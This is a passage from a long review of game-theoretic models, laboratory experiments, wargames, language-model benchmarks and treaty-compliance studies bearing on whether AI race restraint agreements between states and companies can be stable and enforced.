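Suppose cooperation is worth 1, winning a race is worth 2, and a race has a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe. If rivals discover cheating so quickly that the first defector wins only half the time, defection is worth 0.8 and both states cooperate. If slow detection lets the defector win 90 per cent of the time, defection is worth 1.44 and the agreement fails. The agreement holds as long as the defector's chance of winning is below 62.5 per cent. In Aarne and Petrie's own example, winning is worth 1.5 and the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent, which raises the threshold to 74 per cent.

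They also state that cooperation is stable whatever the defector's chance of winning if P(doom) exceeds 1/U(W), but their inequality gives a threshold of 1 − 1/U(W). The difference matters most when winning is very valuable. If winning is worth 4, an agreement is stable under their rule once P(doom) exceeds 25 per cent, but the correct threshold is 75 per cent.

Setting the payoff for losing at 0 also favours cooperation. Aarne and Petrie concede that a state would probably prefer defeat by a human rival to destruction by AI, and that allowing for this could make defection more tempting. If losing were worth 0.5 in the example with fast detection, defection would be worth exactly 1 and the margin of safety would disappear.

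A state that is ahead may not want to join. If winning is worth 1.5 and the risk is 10 per cent, a leader that expects to win 80 per cent of the time values the race at 1.08. The laggard would have to offer concessions that raise the value of cooperation above 1.08 for the leader.

If chips only report what they do, members still hold large amounts of unrestricted compute, and a very fast race could follow if the agreement broke down. Chips that block forbidden work prevent this as long as the blocking works, but a state that found a way around it could pull far ahead while its rivals' chips were still restricted.

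### Inspections that become more expensive

Members also have to be willing to pay for detection. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models an agreement in which a leading country and a follower six months behind both pause capability research. Either can resume in secret. If the other finds out in time, it resumes too, and the two race.

In his main example T is 3.2, R is 2.5, P is 1.0 and S is 0.6, which is a prisoner's dilemma. A country that cheats and has a chance q of timely discovery expects qP + (1 − q)T. Complying is at least as good when q is at least (T − R)/(T − P), which is about 32 per cent here. The same fraction sets the required weight in the repeated game. Inspectors can therefore deter cheating without being nearly certain to catch it, though at that threshold a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 per cent of the time.

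To be in time, inspectors must discover a secret programme before the follower catches up with the paused leader. Gan assumes that each country's stock of compute keeps growing during the pause, so a secret programme that starts later runs faster. Catching up would take 12 months if the programme started when the pause began, 8.6 months if it started after one year of compliance, and 5.7 months after two. Inspectors therefore have less time as the pause goes on, and monitoring must become more intensive and more costly. After month 18.9, the monitoring needed would cost more than either country gains from cooperating. Halving the price of monitoring would extend the agreement to month 31.8, while doubling it would prevent any agreement. By comparison, the AI Futures Project's Plan A proposes that the United States and China pause for five years.

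Near-equal rivals have even less time. If the follower had as much compute as the leader but was still six months behind, it could catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. A treaty could partly offset this by committing both sides to the same safety research. That makes cooperation safer, which raises R and, in Gan's example, extends the agreement to month 25.5.

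These dates are illustrative. Gan acknowledges that no evidence guides the values he gives to national survival and strategic control. He also assumes that a follower wins a decisive advantage once it passes the paused leader. In his simulation, however, a leader that paused for the full 36 months while the follower cheated would still finish first. If finishing first is what matters, the follower has much less to gain by cheating than the example assumes.

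### Fines and the decision to join

Larger fines make membership riskier even for a company that intends to comply, because inspectors make mistakes and the company may break a rule without its managers knowing. If neither could happen, larger fines would add no risk for that company.

In the earlier example, Cedar valued honest membership at 3, cheating at 5 and staying outside at 2 once outsiders lost access to chips or contracts. Suppose that inspectors fine a cheater half the time and an honest member 10 per cent of the time. With a fine of F, honest membership is worth 3 − 0.1F and cheating is worth 5 − 0.5F. Honest membership beats cheating if F is above 5 and beats staying outside if F is below 10, so Cedar joins and complies if the fine is between the two. A smaller fine leads Cedar to cheat, and a larger one keeps it out.

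If inspectors fine only a quarter of cheaters and mistakenly fine 10 per cent of compliant companies, the fine must exceed 13.3 to deter cheating but stay below 10 for Cedar to join, so no fine works. If they mistakenly fine only 2 per cent, any fine between about 8.7 and 50 works, even though they catch no more cheaters. When companies can refuse to sign an agreement, accurate inspections may therefore matter more than heavy penalties.

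### Punishing and rewarding rivals

Developers could also enforce safety among themselves. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models pairs of developers racing over many rounds for a large prize. Safe development costs money and is slower. Unsafe development may end in a disaster that wipes out the unsafe developer's winnings. The model uses evolutionary game theory, in which developers tend to copy whichever strategy earns more.

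If unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast as safe development, safe development spreads without any help when the risk of disaster is above 78 per cent. Between 33 and 78 per cent, unsafe development spreads even though the group would do better if everyone were safe. Below 33 per cent, unsafe development is better for the group as well, because the extra speed is worth more than the expected losses. Copying a rival's previous move, which can sustain cooperation in many repeated games, makes no difference here because the final prize is so large compared with earnings along the way that speed determines the outcome.

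A developer can punish an unsafe rival by slowing it down, for example by reporting it to the authorities or refusing to collaborate, though this also slows the punisher. It can reward a safe rival by helping it go faster. In the middle range of risk, punishment usually reduces unsafe development more than reward does, and it can help even when it slows the punisher as much as the target. Reward works better only when developers give up a lot of their own speed to provide it and the rival gains far more speed than they lose. When the risk is low, however, effective punishment suppresses fast development that would have benefited the group, while reward does not. Han and colleagues therefore favour rewards where the risk is unknown and punishment where it is known to be high.

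This advice depends on the model's assumption that a disaster harms only the careless developer. If a disaster also harmed rival developers and the public, unsafe development would benefit the group in fewer cases, and there would be less reason to fear punishing it too much.

In a later model, developers choose whether to make a safety commitment, and only those that commit and then cheat are punished. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) finds that this preserves fast development when the risk is low and reduces unsafe development in the middle range. The results are similar whether the punishment comes from rivals or an outside institution.

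The rule works partly because committed developers act safely only towards partners that have also committed. They race against anyone else, so an outsider gains nothing from their restraint. They can treat partners differently because the model has developers meet in pairs. A real company has one development programme and cannot slow it for one rival while speeding it up for another, so the model leaves out much of the free-riding problem. Han and colleagues leave commitments among larger groups to future work.

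### The threat of sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe a much harsher penalty in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argue that a state seeking dominance through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project with cyberattacks or, if necessary, physical strikes on data centres. They call this deterrent "mutual assured AI malfunction", by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction.

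Sabotage works as a penalty by lowering the value of defecting. In the example where slow detection made defection worth 1.44, suppose a rival could disable the project and leave the defector with nothing. A 31 per cent chance of successful sabotage would be enough to bring the value of defecting below 1. The threat itself requires no treaty or inspector, which is its main attraction where states don't trust each other.

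The threat still depends on a rival detecting a dangerous project before it succeeds. Progress from better algorithms is harder to detect than a new data centre. An attack on a harmless project could also start a war, which would do far more harm than a mistaken fine. A state could reduce its exposure to attack by hardening or dispersing its data centres. According to Gan, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that advances in technology may make this kind of deterrence temporary.

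The state making the threat must also prefer carrying it out to doing nothing. The problem is milder in Gan's model, where a country responds to cheating only by resuming its own development. It prefers to do so in his main example, but when he uses the much higher risks from his simulation, where a race ends in catastrophe 80 per cent of the time, the leader would rather keep waiting. No amount of monitoring then deters the follower until about six months of safety research have made a race more survivable. A state that might provoke a nuclear power by bombing its data centres has even more reason to hesitate.

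A state can also use sabotage to try to win the race. Han and colleagues note that a developer might attack a competitor to gain speed, but they model only safe developers punishing unsafe ones. Their favourable results for punishment therefore provide little evidence about a world in which the racers sabotage each other.

### Why large coalitions tend to unravel

*Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), by the economist Scott Barrett, defines an agreement as stable if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. Barrett found that a large membership can be stable mainly when cooperation adds little to what states would do on their own, and that only small coalitions tend to last when cooperation would add a great deal.

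In a simple version of the theory, ten identical states each choose an amount of restraint. Each unit gives every state a benefit of 1, and a state that supplies q units loses q²/2. A state acting alone supplies 1 unit, because beyond that it would lose more from further restraint than it would gain. In a coalition of k members, each member counts the benefits to all members and supplies k units.

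| Members | Payoff to each member | Payoff to a member that leaves |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 9.5 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| 4 | 14 | 15.5 |
| 10 | 50 | 81.5 |

With no agreement, each state gets a payoff of 9.5. If all ten cooperate, each gets 50, but a state that leaves gets 81.5 because it saves most of its costs while the other nine keep cooperating. Leaving becomes profitable once there are four members, so the largest stable coalition has three. It achieves only about 12 per cent of the possible gain. Adding more states does not change this limit.

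A large coalition can be stable under other assumptions, for instance when restraint requires so little sacrifice relative to its benefits that states would exercise most of it without a treaty. A treaty with many signatories may therefore have changed their behavior little.

A limit of three members may be less restrictive for AI if only three developers or states matter, because the coalition could then include all of them. Even that coalition might fail, because leaving may be more rewarding than the model assumes. The model treats restraint like cutting pollution, where an outsider saves money and still enjoys cleaner air. An outsider in an AI race may also take customers from the members or gain a military advantage over them.

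### Tipping thresholds

Members can make leaving less attractive by refusing to trade with outsiders, as the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals did for the substances it controlled. Barrett's later work explains how such a rule can produce a tipping threshold. A state that joins a small coalition must cut trade with most of the world, but once the coalition is large, a state loses most of its trade by staying outside.

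Suppose there are again ten states, that complying with an agreement lowers a state's payoff by 2, and that each lost trading partner lowers it by 1. Members and outsiders don't trade with each other. If five other states have joined, a state loses 6 by joining (4 from lost partners and 2 from complying) and 5 by staying out, so it stays out. If six others have joined, it loses 5 by joining and 6 by staying out, so it joins. Every remaining state then has an even stronger reason to join.

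This creates two stable outcomes, one in which nobody joins and one in which everyone does. As in a trust dilemma, the difficulty is moving from the first to the second, because the first state to join would lose 11. The treaty can remove that risk by having no effect until seven states have ratified it. A state then loses nothing by ratifying early, and when the treaty takes effect, each member has six partners and prefers to remain.

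A clause requiring a minimum number of ratifications may not work without the trade restriction. In the earlier example, suppose the treaty takes effect only if all ten states join. Each should accept, since it would get 50 instead of 9.5. But if one refuses, the other nine can still get 41.5 each by going ahead without it. The refusing state can foresee this and expects 81.5. The clause gives it a reason to join only if the other nine would give up their own gains when it stays out.

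Trade restrictions raise a similar doubt, because members lose business when they enforce them. The threat is most credible if outsiders depend on something that members can easily withhold. Advanced chips could meet that condition if the states controlling a chokepoint all joined the agreement, but a coalition without those states would have much less to withhold.

### Changing the price of speed and safety

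Some proposals would change the cost of safety instead of adding penalties. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models AI developers as buying compute and dividing it between performance, which helps them win the race, and safety, which lowers the risk of disaster. The paper examines what happens when a government or supplier changes the price of compute.

For identical developers, a higher price for compute improves safety only if better performance makes a system much harder to keep safe. If safety and performance respond equally to compute, a 1 per cent rise in performance must reduce safety by more than 1 per cent for this to happen. Otherwise, cheaper compute improves safety, because developers can afford more of both safety and performance.

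A large enough subsidy to a single developer can make disaster very unlikely, because its rivals can no longer compete and it can spend the subsidised compute on safety. A moderate subsidy may instead intensify the race. If one developer is more careful only because it fears disaster more, subsidising it can lead its less careful rival to cut corners to keep up, and under many of the values tested the less careful developer is the better one to subsidise. These results are patterns rather than proofs, since they come from solving the model for a range of selected values. They also assume that developers value performance only for the sake of winning, whereas a company that wants advanced AI as soon as possible might spend a subsidy on speed even with no rival left.

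The subsidies in this model are not tied to safety, and Jensen and colleagues leave discounts in return for safety commitments to future work. The repeated game indicates why such a condition would matter. An unconditional subsidy worth 1 a round raises T, R and P equally, so (T − R)/(T − P) stays at 0.5 in the earlier example. If a developer loses the subsidy once the supplier discovers cheating, T and R rise to 6 and 4 while P stays at 1. The fraction falls to 0.4, so restraint can last even if the developer is less patient. With a detection lag of three rounds, the required weight falls from 0.79 to 0.74.

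*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) proposes a self-funding scheme in which an independent matchmaker arranges deals between AI companies to share compute, data or research. Because these deals speed up development, the matchmaker charges a fee equal to the expected harm from the extra speed and spends the money on alignment research. The fee is a Pigouvian tax, which charges people for the harm their transactions do to others. Companies take part voluntarily because arranging the same deals themselves would cost more, and the matchmaker excludes any company that tries to bypass it.

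Companies will refuse a deal if the fee exceeds what the deal is worth to them. Suppose a deal is worth 10 to two companies together and raises the chance of disaster by one percentage point. If a disaster would cost 500, the fee is 5 and the deal goes ahead. If it would cost 2,000, the fee is 20, so the companies refuse and the research fund gets nothing. Kapelko expects the gains from cooperation to exceed any reasonable fee by a wide margin but estimates neither the gains nor the fee. A company that makes no deals pays nothing and can race as before.

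The scheme also fails if too much of the funded research makes AI more capable as well as safer. Kapelko proves that above a critical share of such research, arranging more deals cannot help, because the fund speeds up the race faster than it improves safety. In a stricter version of the calculation, if any of the research has this effect, expanding the scheme far enough does harm. The matchmaker would therefore have to measure how much each project contributes to capability before funding it. Kapelko accepts that researchers still dispute how to separate safety from capability contributions in interpretability, the study of how AI models work internally.

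## Experiments and simulations with people and AI models

The models in the last two sections assume that companies and states work out what serves them best and then do it. Experimenters can check whether people behave that way by having volunteers play a game and paying them according to its payoffs.

### A two-player AI race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han describe an experiment that simulated an AI race. They recruited volunteers online, paired them at random and analysed the choices of 338 people. Each person played a company racing a competitor for "technological supremacy". In every round, each player chose either a safe move, which took them 1 step forward, or an unsafe move, which took them 1.5 steps and earned more points immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round from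 the fifth on had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. The player who had gone further won 100 points, worth £2.

A player who won or tied could then suffer a setback and lose every point from the race. The chance of a setback rose with the player's share of unsafe moves, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group. With a maximum of 60 per cent, a player who had made unsafe moves half the time had a 30 per cent chance of a setback. Players who lost the race faced no such risk, and a setback did not harm the other player.

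Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two predictions before collecting data. They expected people to play safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent. They also expected people's general taste for risk, measured by a choice between gambles, to predict unsafe play. Neither prediction held. From the second round on, players chose the unsafe move 55.8 per cent of the time when the maximum risk was 60 per cent and 56.4 per cent of the time when it was 90 per cent.

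At a maximum risk of 10 per cent, the figure was 64.0 per cent. But the researchers added this group after seeing how the others had behaved, and 69 per cent of its members were South African, compared with 23 per cent in the group with a maximum risk of 60 per cent and 43 per cent in the group with a maximum risk of 90 per cent. Once the analysis allowed for nationality and other personal characteristics, the gap was small enough to be due to chance.

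The rules of the game may explain why the maximum risk mattered so little. In a nine-round race against someone who always moves safely, a single unsafe move is enough to win, and it earns 110.4 points unless there is a setback. The chance of a setback is about 7 per cent if the maximum risk is 60 per cent, and 10 per cent if it is 90 per cent. The expected payoffs are therefore about 103 and 99 points, compared with 59 for staying safe and tying, so raising the maximum risk hardly reduced the incentive to break a joint restraint.

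Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for patterns they had not planned to test. Players were more likely to choose the unsafe move if their opponent had just done so. The coefficient in their fullest analysis is 0.607, which multiplies the odds of an unsafe move by about 1.8. A player who would otherwise choose the unsafe move half the time would choose it about 65 per cent of the time. In the type of analysis they had preregistered, the coefficient is less than half as large, at 0.282, and narrowly misses statistical significance.

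The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the title implies. In the fullest analysis, each step of lead is associated with about a quarter lower odds of an unsafe move, but only after a round in which both players moved safely. After a player's own unsafe move, the estimated odds rise with the lead instead. A simpler analysis that pools all these cases finds no clear effect of position. A player's position also depends partly on earlier unsafe moves, so the data cannot fully separate the effect of being behind from the habits of players who fall behind. The researchers describe these results only as associations.

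Every pair competed in the same kind of race for one large prize, with no inspector and no way to make a binding promise. The experiment therefore tests how people respond to competitive pressure, but not whether an agreement or an institution would relieve it.

### Leaders, followers and equals

Experimenters can better isolate the effect of being behind by setting the starting positions themselves. In *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, Kassab and Xie (2025) had 94 people run 470 two-player races to a patent. In each round a player invested 0, 1 or 2 points, with the second point costing more than the first, and the first player to accumulate 16 points of knowledge won the prize. Players paid for their investments whether or not they won. Players who were level invested about 1.7 points a round on average, leaders about 1.5 and followers about 0.9. Those who started ahead won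 roughly 95 per cent of the time.

Followers eased off in the patent race, while there is some sign that followers in the AI race took more risks. This is probably because a follower in the patent race pays for extra effort and gets nothing back if it loses, whereas an unsafe move in the AI race earns more immediately and only a winner can suffer for it. A real developer that has fallen behind is somewhere between the two, because it must pay for its chips whatever happens but may bear little of the harm from a careless release. Making developers liable for that harm would make their situation more like the patent race.

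The high effort of evenly matched players fits the models in which parity intensifies a race. But in an earlier experiment by Silipo (2005), which Kassab and Xie summarise, players could choose to cooperate on research, and evenly matched players were more likely than unequal rivals to do so at the start. They then stopped cooperating as they neared the end of the race. Parity may therefore help an agreement begin, as Fudenberg and Koh's model predicts, without sustaining it once the race is nearly over.

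### Repeated play

Economists have run many experiments in which pairs play a prisoner's dilemma repeatedly without knowing which round is the last. Pedro Dal Bó and Guillaume Fréchette pooled the data from these experiments in their 2018 survey *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*. They found that people cooperate more when the future matters enough for cooperation to be stable in theory, but that cooperation rates are high only when cooperating is also a good choice for someone who is quite unsure what the other player will do.

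A calculation with the earlier payoffs shows how much this second condition adds. With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, restraint could last if Alder put a weight of at least 0.5 on the next round. Suppose S is 0 and Birch either follows the grim trigger rule or races from the start. At a weight of 0.55, restraint is Alder's better choice only if Alder sees at least a 69 per cent chance that Birch will hold back. The required chance falls to 50 per cent at a weight of 0.6 and 14 per cent at 0.8. If its members behave like people in the laboratory, an agreement will usually fail when they value the future just enough to sustain it.

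Fernández Domingos and Han use the same survey to interpret their own results. In repeated prisoner's dilemmas, too, people's attitudes to risk only weakly predict whether they cooperate, and the most common strategies resemble tit for tat, which copies the opponent's last move. Players who use such strategies match restraint as readily as racing, so the first few moves matter a great deal.

### Not knowing where danger begins

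AI developers do not know how capable a system must be to become catastrophic. Research on climate agreements suggests that this uncertainty could damage cooperation more than uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, had 400 German students play a game in groups of ten, without telling them that it was about climate.

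Each student could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each. Every chip earned €0.05 for each member of the group. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, each member lost €15. Before buying, each student proposed a group target and pledged an individual amount, knowing that neither was binding.

With the danger threshold fixed at 150, eight of ten groups avoided the loss. When the students knew only that the loss would be between €10 and €20, all ten groups avoided it. When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, no group bought enough chips to be safe, and nine of the ten were certain to suffer the loss. The average group bought 151 chips when the threshold was known and 77 when it was uncertain. But proposals rose from 152 chips to 166, because students used them to encourage others to give more.

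Uncertainty about the threshold explains the collapse because it turns a trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma. If the threshold is known to be 150 and the other nine students buy 15 chips each, the tenth can spend €6 on 15 chips and prevent the loss for everyone, including their own loss of €15. If the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, and the group's total is already in that range, one more €1 chip lowers the chance of the loss by only one percentage point. The buyer gains 15 cents from the lower risk and the usual 5 cents, so they end up 80 cents worse off, even though the chip is worth €2 to the group.

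Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, looked for the amount of uncertainty at which cooperation breaks down. They compared five ranges for the tipping point, all with the same midpoint, testing each with ten groups of ten students. Their theory predicted that groups could avoid the loss if the range was no wider than about 16 chips.

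| Where the danger threshold could lie | Groups that made sure of avoiding the loss | Students who bought at least what they had pledged |
|---|---|---|
| 150 exactly | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

In the 145 to 155 range, the six groups that fell short still had at least a 30 per cent chance of escaping the loss. The break comes between ranges 10 and 20 chips wide, as the theory predicted. The results for the narrowest and widest ranges match the 2012 results so closely that they probably come from the same sessions. They should therefore not count as a replication.

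Nobody can state the danger level of an AI system to within a few per cent, which suggests that fear of a catastrophe alone will not hold an agreement together. But people can tolerate a wider range of uncertainty about the threshold when the stakes are higher. In the theory behind the experiment, doubling the loss to €30 would double the tolerable range to about 32 chips. An uncertain threshold also seems to be better than none, since people cooperate more when they face one, according to *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*.

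Governments could choose a precise limit of their own, such as a cap on training compute. Everyone would know the limit, but exceeding it would not trigger a catastrophe, so the governments would have to penalize violations themselves. Barrett and Dannenberg reach a similar conclusion about climate and recommend trade restrictions or shared technical standards.

### Letting groups choose their rules

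Even if some rules make cooperation easier, the parties still have to adopt them. Barrett and Dannenberg (2015), in *Tipping versus Cooperating to Supply a Public Good*, asked groups of five students to vote on which of two games to play. One was a prisoner's dilemma, in which each student earned 10 tokens if everyone contributed and 5 if nobody did, and contributions benefited even those who gave nothing. In the other game, only contributors shared in the benefits, which created a tipping threshold.

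The groups voted four times and played five rounds after each vote. For 20 groups, full cooperation in the tipping game also paid 10 tokens. Eleven of them chose the tipping game at the first vote, and the other nine switched to it at the second. For another 20 groups, the tipping game had an extra cost that reduced the payoff from full cooperation to 8 tokens, much as wasteful enforcement might reduce the gains from a treaty. None of these groups chose the tipping game at the first vote, and ten never did.

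Those ten groups seem to have made a mistake. Among groups with the costlier option, the share of students who contributed in the prisoner's dilemma fell from 62 per cent in the first round to 5 per cent in the twentieth. Groups that played the tipping game reached full contribution every time. The groups chose their own game, so the ones that switched might have been more cooperative to begin with. But among students who voted for the prisoner's dilemma and were outvoted, three quarters earned more after the change to the tipping game than before.

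Groups that cooperated moderately well early in the prisoner's dilemma were the least likely to leave it, so they ended up earning less than they could have. A voluntary pause among AI companies could likewise leave the companies worse off if it worked well enough to make a stricter agreement look unnecessary.

Repeated voting may correct such mistakes. Barrett and Dannenberg describe two earlier experiments in which people could vote for fines on defection in a two-player prisoner's dilemma. Only about half voted for the fines at first, although groups that adopted them earned more. In the experiment that let people vote again before each of five rounds, only two of twenty groups still played without fines by the end.

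All these votes bound the minority, and a student who disliked the result could not leave the group. The experiments therefore leave out much of the free-riding problem, although they show that people can learn to prefer enforceable rules. The tipping game also withheld the whole benefit from anyone who did not contribute, whereas an outsider denied chips or contracts under an AI agreement would still benefit from the safety that members' restraint provides.

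Linking an agreement to trade can also backfire. In Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, the link helped or hurt depending on how much the players stood to gain from trade compared with the shared goal. A government that makes chip sales conditional on safety commitments may lose some of its existing trade without getting the commitments.

### Wargames

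Policy wargames give players much richer choices than these experiments do. In Intelligence Rising, participants play governments and AI companies through several years of imagined AI development, while facilitators judge what happens. Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues reviewed the series in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2025), drawing on the experience of facilitators who ran 43 games over four years. Races tended to make the imagined world less stable. International agreements appeared repeatedly, but players struggled to make them robust. Cybersecurity often became important.

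A wargame can reveal moves that a model leaves out, such as stealing a rival's system during a negotiation. It is much less useful for measuring how often agreements hold. The main record is what facilitators noticed and remembered, and the facilitators also decide whether a player's gamble succeeds. No matched set of games tested the effect of adding, say, an inspectorate while keeping everything else the same. Players' choices may also reflect what they had read about AI races.

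### What language models choose

Researchers can put thousands of dilemmas to AI language models at little cost. In *GT-HARMBENCH*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 1,535 scenarios based on a catalogue of AI risks. In one, a defence minister must decide whether to limit autonomous weapons or speed up their deployment while a rival state makes the same choice. Each scenario is structured as one of six simple games. For the main results, the researchers paired each model with itself and counted how often the two choices together produced the highest total payoff.

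The models reached that outcome in 61 per cent of scenarios overall, in 47 per cent of the prisoner's dilemmas and in 57 per cent of the trust dilemmas. Rates varied widely between models. In the prisoner's dilemmas, Claude 4.5 Opus cooperated with itself 98 per cent of the time, while Grok 4.1 Fast did so 2 per cent of the time. Both faced the same payoffs, so the gap must come from the models and how their developers trained them.

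The presentation of the games also strongly affected the models' choices. When Cobben and colleagues removed the stories from the prisoner's dilemmas and left only the payoffs, the models defected 91 per cent of the time on average. In games where both players had to pick the same option, shuffling the order of the options lowered the success rate by 10.5 percentage points.

Six of the models also received descriptions of institutions that might help. A trusted mediator who recommended an action to each side raised the rate of best joint outcomes by 31 percentage points, while binding contracts raised it by only 3. In games of Chicken, the worst result is a crash, which happens when neither side gives way. Crashes rose from 6 per cent to 38 per cent with contracts and to 26 per cent with messages, because a model that expected the other side to yield often went straight ahead.

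These results are weak evidence of how states would behave. The models had nothing to lose, and another language model had written the scenarios. The mediator and the contracts were only paragraphs added to a prompt, so the test shows how models respond to a description of an institution, not whether the institution would work. States also make choices through bargaining among ministries, legislators and companies, which a single answer from one model does not reproduce. Pairing a model with itself probably overstates cooperation, since success was 6 points lower when different models were paired.

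The findings would be more relevant if governments or companies let AI agents advise them or negotiate for them. The choice of model could then matter as much as the terms of the agreement. But the results could become outdated quickly. Providers withdrew two of the models before the researchers could repeat the test.

### How far the results carry over to AI governance

The people in these experiments had little at stake. Players in the AI race experiment could earn at most £5 on top of a fixed £2, for about 20 minutes' work. The threshold and tipping experiments used students at one German university. None of the players had to answer to shareholders, voters or generals. A minister who believes restraint is wise may still lose office for letting a rival get ahead, and an executive may lose investors. Domestic politics can also favour restraint, if the public is more afraid of AI than its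 leaders are.

Larger stakes could change behaviour in either direction. A company might calculate more carefully than a student with €11 to spend, and so come closer to the self-interested choices that theory predicts. In the experiment with a threshold between 100 and 200, theory predicted that nobody would buy any chips, yet the groups bought 77 on average, largely because the first ten chips were cheap. If real restraint requires large sacrifices from the start, there may be less of this goodwill. On the other hand, governments can spend years building trust and checking each other's claims, while the students exchanged pledges only once.

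Defenders of experiments reply that history can never isolate a cause the way an experiment can. When governments agreed in Copenhagen in 2009 to keep global warming below 2°C, the economy, the science and the people in office were also changing, and no one can rerun that conference with a more certain threshold. In the laboratory, Barrett and Dannenberg changed only the range of the threshold, from 145–155 to 140–160, and the number of groups that made themselves safe fell from four to none.

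This reply is persuasive about the direction of an effect but much less so about its size. We can reasonably expect a clearer danger line, or a rule that keeps outsiders from sharing the benefits, to help states cooperate too, because the incentives behind those results do not depend on who the players are. But the success of eight out of ten student groups does not mean that 80 per cent of AI agreements would succeed. The results are more credible where they agree with events outside the laboratory. Barrett and Dannenberg point out that the countries in Copenhagen behaved much like their students with an uncertain threshold, agreeing on a goal and then pledging too little to reach it.

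The same defence is weaker for the AI race experiment, because its most prominent findings compare players who made different choices, and the researchers controlled only the maximum risk. They suggest adding monitoring, binding commitments, liability or a coordinated slowdown to the game. In the original race, players saw each other's moves after every round. A simple variation would show some pairs those moves three rounds late, which could test whether slow detection undermines restraint as much as the repeated-game formula predicts.

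## Statistical studies of whether treaties change behaviour

Treaties provide a long record of how governments behave when the stakes are real. The simplest test of a treaty is how often its members comply, and by that measure most treaties succeed. By the early 1990s, a group of political scientists and lawyers had concluded that states usually keep their agreements and that punishment does little to explain why. They blamed most violations on vague wording, weak administration or social and economic upheaval, and recommended better dispute resolution, technical and financial help, and more transparency.

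Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argued in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (1996) that high compliance may only mean that most treaties require very little. Their example is a school orchestra that cuts its rehearsals by three quarters and still plays few wrong notes because it has switched to easier music. Governments also choose what to commit to, and they rarely spend years negotiating a treaty they expect to break.

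Downs and colleagues therefore measure a treaty's depth, which is how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. If Alder already tests every model for eight weeks and signs an agreement that requires six, it will comply perfectly without changing its behaviour. Researchers can't observe what Alder would have done without signing, so they have to estimate it from what Alder was doing when it signed or from the trend before then.

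Deeper treaties need stronger penalties. In Downs and colleagues' example, two countries would each charge a tariff of 100 per cent without a treaty. As the required cut gets larger, the gain from cheating grows faster than the benefit of cooperating. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 per cent needs only two periods of retaliation to deter cheating, but the countries could not sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent even if retaliation never ended. States' compliance with shallow treaties that lack penalties is therefore weak evidence that they would comply with a deep one.

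Downs and colleagues reviewed American arms control agreements since 1945 and found that few had forced large changes of plan. Trade fits their argument better. Under GATT, the postwar tariff agreement, either party to a dispute could block a ruling. When governments agreed on much deeper liberalisation in the 1990s, they also created the World Trade Organization, where approval to retaliate is automatic unless every member objects. But trade is only one case, and governments may have accepted tougher enforcement because they already trusted each other more. Downs and colleagues also concede that their argument fails if prisoner's dilemmas are rare among the problems that treaties address, since a trust dilemma calls for little punishment.

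### The dispute over IMF Article VIII

Members of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) choose when to accept Article VIII of its founding treaty. A government that accepts it promises not to restrict payments for ordinary foreign trade, for instance by rationing the foreign currency importers need. Until then, it may keep the restrictions it already has. Governments accepted at different times over several decades, so researchers can compare those that had made the promise with those that had not.

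Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, made this comparison using regression to adjust for measured differences between governments. She found that governments that had accepted Article VIII were less likely to restrict payments than otherwise similar governments that had not. She attributes this mainly to reputation, because a government that breaks a formal promise may alarm investors and trading partners. Governments were also more likely to commit and comply if others in their region did so. That pattern resembles a trust dilemma, but it could also arise because neighbouring economies tend to go through good and bad times together.

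The adjustment works only for measured differences. Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, objected that governments may accept Article VIII for reasons missing from the data, and that the same reasons may keep them from restricting payments later. The treaty would then screen governments by their willingness to comply, without constraining any of them.

An invented example shows how large this selection effect can be. Suppose governments determined to open their economies (reformers) restrict payments in 20 per cent of years, and all others do so in 60 per cent. If 80 of 100 governments that accept Article VIII are reformers, that group will restrict payments in 28 per cent of years. If only 20 of 100 governments that stay out are reformers, that group will do so in 52 per cent. The gap is 24 percentage points, even though the treaty has had no effect.

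Von Stein tried to correct for hidden differences by modelling a government's decision to accept the commitment together with its later decision on whether to restrict payments. Her method lets unmeasured influences on the first decision also affect the second. If governments that looked unlikely to accept did so anyway, and then had unusually few restrictions, the model can explain this by a hidden trait instead of the commitment. After this correction, she found that the commitment itself did little to constrain governments.

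Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, accepted that selection was a serious problem but disputed both her theory and her estimate. A treaty can screen and constrain at the same time, so evidence of screening doesn't rule out a real effect. In the example above, if accepting Article VIII also lowered each government's rate of restrictions by 5 points, the gap would be 29 points, with 24 from screening and 5 from the treaty.

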